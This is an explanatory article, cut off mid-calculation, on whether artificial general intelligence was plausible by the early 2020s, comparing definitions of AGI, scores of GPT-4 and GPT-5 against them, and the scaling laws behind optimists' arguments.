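# Whether artificial general intelligence was plausible by the early 2020s

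## The question and the systems it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities comparable to a human's. In *Position*, a paper on defining and measuring AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology and say it caught on among computer scientists in 2001. For a long time AGI was mostly a topic for philosophers. Between 2018 and 2023, AI researchers began to argue over whether it could exist by the early 2020s, and soon afterwards over whether it already did.

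The argument developed around large language models, which are neural networks (adjustable mathematical functions) that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known are GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-4, from 2023, both built by the company OpenAI. One side thought that making such models larger would lead to AGI or already had. The other side thought the models lacked abilities that general intelligence needs. The two sides also disagreed from the start about how demanding the standard for AGI should be.

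### Three claims

"AGI is near" can mean at least three things, and people in this dispute often shifted between them. It can be a forecast that AGI will exist by the early 2020s, a description, in 2023, of systems that anyone could use, or a claim that the techniques of the time would reach AGI if scaled up enough, whenever that happened.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and research director of OpenAI, said in a November 2018 conference speech that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility," according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018). He pointed mostly to the speed of recent progress. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had dropped from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016. Programs were beating professionals at Go and the video game Dota 2, and the computing power used to train neural networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years.

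This claim is weaker than it sounds, because "near term" has no year attached and a serious possibility may still not come about. In another interview, Voices in AI's *Episode 85*, Sutskever said that computers would eventually match people in every way and that "we don't know when". The absence of AGI in 2023 would therefore not refute him, though it would count against someone who had predicted AGI by that year. His claim was still bold for 2018. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay from the same months, makes the opposite case, arguing that if AGI were within ten years, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time, and that nothing comparable had followed the Go program AlphaGo, which played Lee Sedol in March 2016.

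In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that AGI had already arrived. As Morris and colleagues summarise their argument, generality is the property that matters, and the leading models of 2023 had it because they could discuss most topics, carry out many kinds of task and work in several languages. This claim can be tested on existing systems, though the verdict will depend on how well a system must do things as well as on how many things it can do.

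Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and the most persistent critic of the claim about method, usefully words it as the hypothesis that AGI "might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation". The hypothesis gives no date, which makes it hard to test because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the model was too small. A weakness that persisted as models grew would count against it. Marcus (2025) put the investment based on the hypothesis at around half a trillion dollars.

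Nando de Freitas believed that scale would lead to AGI but did not think AGI existed yet. He was a research director at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the last-named author on the paper about Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", and added that solving the challenges of scale "is what will deliver AGI". Another researcher asked him how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell it from a human. He answered "Far still", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*, which quotes the Independent.

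De Freitas counted more than bigger models as scale. His list also included smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data", and in a second tweet, which The Next Web reprinted, he called for research on S4, then a new network design, to give models more memory. Because some of these changes are inventions rather than increases in size, the hypothesis that Marcus attacks, which allows no fundamental innovation, is stricter than the one de Freitas wrote down. Judging who was right therefore requires deciding how much redesign still counts as scaling.

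### How a language model works

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the output on. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them towards values that work. Researchers call this deep learning when the network has many layers.

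A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. (Gato's list had 32,000 entries.) Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry on the list as the next one. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has got as far as "is". The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to "Paris" and takes the negative logarithm of it. A probability of 0.5 costs the model 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs it 4.6. The total over a text of *N* tokens is the loss:

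$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the actual token at position *i*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it based on the tokens before it. The program then computes, for each parameter, which direction of change would have reduced the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. It repeats this on more text. The text itself supplies the correct next token, so no person has to label anything, which is why the method can use so much data. To generate text, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

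Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The essayist Gwern Branwen gives about the same amount in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3,640 days of work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training compute does not include the computing used later to run the model.

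A prompt is the text that a user gives the trained model to continue. Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular job well usually meant fine-tuning it, or changing its parameters by training it further on thousands of examples of that job. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) specified the job in the prompt instead. In their "zero-shot" tests, the prompt held only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. In "one-shot" tests it also held one solved example, and in "few-shot" tests it held as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed the same in all these tests, and this way of learning a job from the prompt is called in-context learning.

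LAMBADA, one of the tests they used, asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right with no examples, 72.5 percent with one, and 86.4 percent in the few-shot setting. The few-shot score was apparently higher because the examples made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covers both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a pattern already seen in training. Which of these the model was doing became one of the main points of dispute between the two sides.

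LAMBADA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. A score means little if the questions were in the model's training data, as they may well be when a model is trained on a large part of the web. Researchers call this problem contamination. A bug in the filter left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and the team had to estimate the effect on its scores afterwards. They judged it minimal on most tests and possibly serious on a few.

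### The systems

Five systems carried most of the argument.

| System | Date | Took in | Put out | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Text | Text | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Text | Text | 175 billion |
| Gato (DeepMind) | May 2022 | Text, images, game screens, robot sensor readings | Text, button presses, robot movements | 1.2 billion |
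| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | Text, in conversation | Text | Not published |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Text and images | Text | Not published |

GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes writing that stayed coherent for a page or more, with odd lapses such as fires burning under water. GPT-2 scored 63 percent on the LAMBADA benchmark, while people score above 95 percent. OpenAI worried about misuse and at first published only a much smaller version. It released the full model in November 2019, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported. GPT-3 had the same basic design with over a hundred times as many parameters, so people who believed that scaling up models made them more capable saw it as strong evidence for their view.

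Gato differs from the other systems. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned all its data into tokens, cutting images into small square patches and converting button presses and the forces at a robot's joints into whole numbers. Gato could then choose a robot's next movement by predicting the next token. It trained on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it scored over halfway between random play and the specialist program that had supplied its examples. Gato is one network with one set of parameters, so the writer at The Next Web whose column had provoked de Freitas misdescribed its design by calling it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly." But the complaint has some merit, because Gato had trained on all of those 450 tasks.

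Gato was also smaller than GPT-2, because Reed and colleagues wanted it to run fast enough to control a robot in real time. By the rule of thumb above, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of GPT-3's. Someone who thought such systems mainly needed to be larger could therefore find its middling scores encouraging.

ChatGPT began as a model from the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations for it to imitate and ranked its answers, and further training made it more likely to give the kind of answer they had ranked highly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in a similar way after first training it to predict the next token. GPT-4's size is blank in the table because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose it or the training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders who argued in 2023 about what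 scale had achieved therefore did not know the scale of GPT-4, their main example.

### The people

The optimists disagreed with one another. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, that AGI was still "a good multi-year chunk of time" away and would probably not take the exact form of the current models. By late 2025, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was describing a move from an age of scaling to an age of research. Gwern called GPT-3 "an idiot savant of text" but still took it as support for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple networks become generally intelligent if they and their training are large enough. De Freitas thought in 2022 that the remaining problems were ones of scale. Of the five optimists, only Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that AGI was already here.

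Among the sceptics, Marcus had argued since before GPT-2 that deep learning needed to be combined with other tools, such as systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, worked with him on tests of common sense in which the models made mistakes. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that intelligence lay in how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the founders of deep learning, held that predicting text would not give a machine an adequate model of the physical world. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that high benchmark scores showed understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued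 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language without its meaning.

Several of these people thought AGI would be possible later. Synced reported in 2018 that Marcus saw a path to it through a better understanding of the human mind. According to a 2022 overview in VentureBeat, LeCun expected better network designs to overcome the limits of deep learning eventually, although he preferred the term "human-level intelligence". In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends the tests that Marcus and Davis ran, but he thinks the question of whether larger models will reach AGI is probably badly formed, because he considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept.

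## What counted as AGI, and how GPT-4 fares

People meant very different things by AGI, though Pinker may be too quick to call the concept meaningless. The definitions that mattered in this dispute include a mathematical formula, a line in a company charter, the terms of a bet, a set of levels and a 100-point exam. GPT-4 falls short of most of them, by a margin that depends heavily on the definition.

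### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Chess fits this scheme, with a reward for winning, and so does finding the way out of a maze. Legg and Hutter's score for an agent π is

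$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, and μ is one of them. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. The weight is 1/1,024 if that program has 10 bits and about one in a million if it has 20. With equal weights, the sum could grow without limit because there are infinitely many environments. The weighting also favours agents that try simple explanations of what they observe before complicated ones.

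In principle GPT-4 could be such an agent, using a program that describes each observation and reward in the prompt and treats the model's reply as its next action. But nobody can calculate its score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Nobody can calculate a human score for comparison either, and the formula has no threshold for AGI. *K* also depends on the programming language, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that changing the language can change an agent's score drastically.

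Later researchers tried to turn the idea into a test they could run. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists one such attempt, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, in which an agent has to adapt to a series of interactive environments generated by a program. A test like this doesn't measure knowledge of history or the ability to write good prose, which were among GPT-4's strengths. In that respect it resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

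### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, how a system works inside doesn't matter, and economic value is at least something people know how to measure. But the definition does not specify which humans a system has to outperform, or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

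Morris and colleagues also point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may not have a clear price. Laws, ethical worries or public distrust could also keep a fully capable system out of most jobs, and a definition based on the money it earns would then wrongly exclude it. Morris and colleagues would rather judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

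GPT-4 fails on either reading. It answered when a user prompted it, which is far from high autonomy, and in 2023 it was not better than people at most paid work, even excluding manual work. OpenAI does not seem to have thought otherwise. In July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, the company showed its staff a five-level scale, which Fortune (2024) described. It put the chatbots of the day at Level 1, human-level problem solving at Level 2, systems that can take actions at Level 3, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation at Level 5. As Fortune noted, the scale does not use the term AGI, so it does not settle where AGI begins, but it would be odd to put AGI at the lowest level. *‘It’s missing something’* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the much stronger GPT-5 as a significant step towards AGI, but not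 yet AGI.

The charter became awkward for OpenAI in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about Astra had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions.

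### The terms of a bet

In mid-2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus replied with an open letter offering to bet $100,000 against it. Within about a week others had raised the stake to $500,000, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had not answered by then.

A bet needs terms, and so Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, wrote some. By AGI he meant a flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He later said he had consulted Legg and Ben Goertzel, two of the people who brought the term into use, and Legg said he was happy with the definition. The emphasis on reliability comes from Marcus's view that deep learning copes with everyday cases, for which there is plenty of data,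 and breaks down on rare ones. He then listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029, adapted from criteria that he and Davis had drafted for someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus:

1. Watch a film and give an accurate account of the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer the same sort of questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
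3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and turn them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three, since three separate systems would not be general. This seems a fair standard for human-level ability, because an ordinary adult who can follow a film, follow a novel and cook would pass. The two expert tasks offer other ways to reach three.

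GPT-4 could not watch a film and had no body to cook with. At its release, it also could not take in a novel of normal length at once, so it could have passed at most two tests, unless feeding it the book in pieces counts. It also lacked reliability. Marcus and Davis (2023) complained in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that the language models of the time could not multiply five-digit numbers, stick to the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up.

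No system has clearly passed any of the five since then. The best evidence comes from another bet, which *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The ten include all of the original tests except cooking, which the two men left out so that the result would not depend on robot hardware. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, around the time of Astra's release, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Marcus has money on the outcome, however, and a panel of judges will decide the bet. There is no comparable recent assessment for cooking, and the published results for Astra are about work on a screen.

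The proof test has probably changed the most. Marcus and Brundage softened it, and it now requires a program to handle 20 papers out of 20, but only papers that rest on theorems and definitions already available in formal libraries. Shortly before Astra's release, Davis still thought the problem was not close to solved. In Marcus's *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he gave the example of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had spent two years on a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Davis argued that if an AI could cut that work to weeks, Buzzard would be using it.

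Soon after the release, OpenAI said it had used Astra to formalise and check a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Another OpenAI model had produced the solution, according to the AGI Society, and outside mathematicians had yet to confirm it. Astra's own solutions to ten open problems also came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But the blog post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* warns that a valid Lean proof may not prove the theorem it is claimed to prove. Formalising a few results that a company has selected is also easier than formalising whatever paper a judge picks.

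### Levels of performance

Most of the definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer. Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, thought it more useful to grade systems, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Their grid measures performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do that well.

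| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
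| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. One practical reason for such a choice, given in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers don't hire people at random for most jobs. To be placed at a level in the general column, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are not required.

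In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only "Emerging" at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. Their grid lists ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, but the paid version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 by then. They also placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, which counts generality as enough for AGI, at the "Emerging" level.

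The label "Emerging AGI" is unfortunate because people can quote it to claim that GPT-4 is an AGI or, by stressing "Emerging", to deny it. Morris and colleagues write that "Competent AGI", one level above GPT-4, best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. They consider OpenAI's charter closer to "Exceptional AGI", three levels above GPT-4. They also acknowledge that the placements are approximate, because there is no standard set of tasks for testing the systems. GPT-4's placement is therefore an informed opinion. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still rated AI as "Emerging".

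### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing list of tasks. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, and Marcus. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests for people. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of test results. They looked at which scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person, and inferred a common ability behind each cluster.

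The exam covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. It leaves out physical skill and economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

| Ability | An example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
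| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
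| Vision | Pick the flat shape that cannot be folded into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Two thirds of GPT-4's points come from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Within these areas, it got full marks for common sense, science, social science, history and writing, but nothing for geometry or calculus. In retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 got the same retrieval scores. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories.

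GPT-4's harshest mark is its zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers deduction, finding a rule from examples, working out what other people know, planning, and adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues call its ability in this area negligible. But their tables use only whole points, so a model that solved a few puzzles, but not enough to earn a point, would get the same zero as one that solved none. If GPT-4 had matched GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning, its total would have been 34.

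GPT-4's zero for vision is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a text-only model, although OpenAI had built it to accept images. GPT-5 earned 2 points for perceiving images and 2 more for working memory involving images. Giving GPT-4 all four points would raise its score to 31.

GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension, including of long documents, so the novel test is probably the closest of Marcus's first three to being passed. GPT-5 earned only 1 of 4 points for visual working memory, a category that includes answering questions about a long film.

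### Are the weights fair?

Equal weights are easy to criticize because they make speed matter as much as reasoning, each counting for a tenth of the total. A model can also earn one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, the same as for planning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

Vision and hearing are the most obvious abilities to remove from this exam, because a deaf or blind adult would lose points on it without anyone doubting their general intelligence. Without those two abilities, GPT-4 scores 27 of 80 points (34 percent) and GPT-5 scores 47 of 80 (59 percent). Working memory includes another 8 points for sounds and images, and removing those too gives GPT-4 27 of 72 (37.5 percent). These changes make a real difference to the scores, but none of them makes GPT-4 look like an AGI.

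No other set of weights would either. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and $s_i$ as the percentage of marks a model earned on ability *i*, the total is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i$$

A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component. GPT-4's best ability is knowledge, at 80 percent, so it would score only 80 percent even if the exam tested nothing else. It would score 60 percent on an exam covering only its three best subjects, which are knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Changing the weights is therefore not enough to make GPT-4 pass, and someone who thinks it was an AGI has to reject the tests or the passing mark. GPT-5, however, has full marks in two abilities, so the weights could decide whether it passes.

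A better objection is that the points should not be added at all. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but in a sum, strong parts can make up for weak ones. Using the lowest of the ten marks as the score instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because neither can store memories, and would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten marks. The objection does not apply at 100 points, where there is no weakness left to make up for, but it does mean that a score of 57 should not be read as 57 percent of the way to AGI.

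### Should a machine sit a human exam?

Human intelligence tests rely on correlations between human abilities. People with large vocabularies tend to do well on other mental tests, so a short vocabulary test helps predict many of their other abilities. A language model may have an enormous vocabulary because it was trained on much of the web, and that vocabulary may not predict its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by testing many specific abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help with abilities that nearly every adult has to the same degree, because a theory built from differences between people could easily omit them.

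Tests can also overstate or understate ability, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. A language model can gain a similar advantage if the test questions were in its training data, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to reword the questions or use new ones. But a test-taker may also do badly because it has trouble perceiving the question. GPT-4 got no marks for recognising letters, probably because it receives text as tokens, which are often whole words. It is hard to say whether this is a gap in its intelligence or something more like poor eyesight.

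A deeper disagreement concerns workarounds. A model with no long-term memory can have its old notes pasted into the prompt, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say they hide a weakness. Morris and colleagues think a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and by that standard notes that work well enough are as good as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that long prompts are expensive and stop working on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the workaround fails by Morris and colleagues' standard too, and the two groups disagree less than it seems. But this depends on how well the workarounds perform, and they can improve.

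The exam is also strict. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that its examples are in English and tied to particular cultures. A score of 100 means mastering everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies, and many educated people would miss some points. A critic could fairly set the passing mark lower, but hardly as low as GPT-4's score of 27.

In late 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official score. However, the exam consists of task descriptions, and anyone can use them to grade a model by hand.

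There is still no agreed standard for judging those models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced after Astra's release that AGI had arrived, but he offered no definition or test, and the AGI Society noted that researchers have no generally accepted test. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang but used its own standard. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* defines the first stage of AGI as software that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, though such software is hard to call general. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the standard towards superintelligence, which is a fair criticism of his bet with Brundage. Brundage cannot win unless AI does at least two of the four tasks that only the most proficient people could do, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The five tests of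 2022 are much closer to ordinary human ability, and GPT-4 failed those as well.

| Definition | Deciding requirement | Verdict on GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | High expected reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | None: nobody can compute the score, and there is no threshold |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | High autonomy, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not AGI |
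| Marcus (2022) | Human-level reliability; one system passes three of five tests | Not AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Generality | AGI |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | For "Competent AGI", at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | "Emerging AGI", one level lower |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Full marks on ten abilities | Not AGI: 27 of 100 points |

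## Scaling laws and the case that AGI was near

OpenAI was arguing that AGI might be close before it released GPT-2. Sutskever's November 2018 speech is the best-known statement of this view, but Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had already argued it before Congress. The *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given to two House subcommittees that June, includes the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". He also gave a talk asking whether anyone could rule out near-term AGI. The case became much stronger in 2020, when researchers found equations for how language models improve with size and GPT-3's performance turned out to fit them.

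### Two trends in 2018

Brockman and Sutskever relied on two trends. One was that neural networks, in a form that dates from the 1980s, kept outperforming other methods in field after field as computers got faster. Besides image recognition and games, Brockman listed speech recognition, fake photographs and machine translation. According to Synced, Sutskever showed that the best English-to-French translation score had risen from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018 on BLEU, which measures how closely machine output matches human translations. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had taught itself by playing 180 years' worth of games every day.

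No single network did all of this; the translation program, for example, could not play Dota. Brockman answered that the method was general even if each network was narrow, since a system that could learn to recognise images could also learn to recognise speech. That is a good reason to expect more narrow successes, but a weaker reason to expect one system that can do everything.

The other trend was in training compute. OpenAI had published an analysis in May 2018 under the title "AI and Compute", which now carries the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. For each well-known system, the company counted the operations used in training or, if a paper gave too little detail, estimated them from the hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. Each chip could do 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed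 that it ran at about a third of full speed:

$$2 \times 0.00158 \times 5.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.0058 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, over 300,000 times as much as training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Moore's law, the trend in computer hardware, doubles every 18 months and would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period.

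Faster chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and spending cannot keep growing forever. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and put the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion. If spending grew tenfold a year, the hardware for a single run would cost as much as that entire budget in less than six years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would limit the trend but thought it could last several more years.

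Another objection was that OpenAI had counted only the richest projects. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* points out that the figures are much less informative if progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. This is a reasonable point about the field as a whole. But AGI would only have to be built once, probably by someone with a lot of money, so the largest training runs seem like the right measure here.

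The 3.5-month doubling in training compute slowed almost immediately. GPT-3 came out two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only about twice as much. At the earlier rate, the increase would have been more than 400-fold. Growth then picked up again. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's.

Brockman told Congress that computing power could grow substantially for at least five more years, but that nobody knew whether this would be enough for AGI. It therefore seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction". This was reasonable, but not much of an argument for AGI. It lacked a way to estimate how much a given amount of extra compute would improve a system.

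### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models using the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2, and measured their average loss per token on text kept out of training. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into numbers and encode their positions. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

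They then looked at one resource at a time. To see the effect of size, they gave models of different sizes plenty of text and trained them nearly until they stopped improving. For data, they took a single model and trained it on smaller and larger portions of the text, stopping when the loss on the held-out text no longer fell. For compute, they worked out which size of model reached the lowest loss on each budget. In each case the results fit a power law, which is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis is a multiplication:

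$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days. Each equation applies only when the other resources are not limiting performance. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and mean little on their own. The exponents matter more because they determine how much the loss falls as each resource increases.

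| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after multiplying it by ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

For compute, the calculation is 10 to the power of −0.050, which is 0.89, so ten times the compute leaves 89 percent of the loss. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 works the same way. Using 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and the outside estimate for GPT-4,

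$$\left(\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{3.1 \times 10^{23}}\right)^{-0.050} \approx 0.81$$

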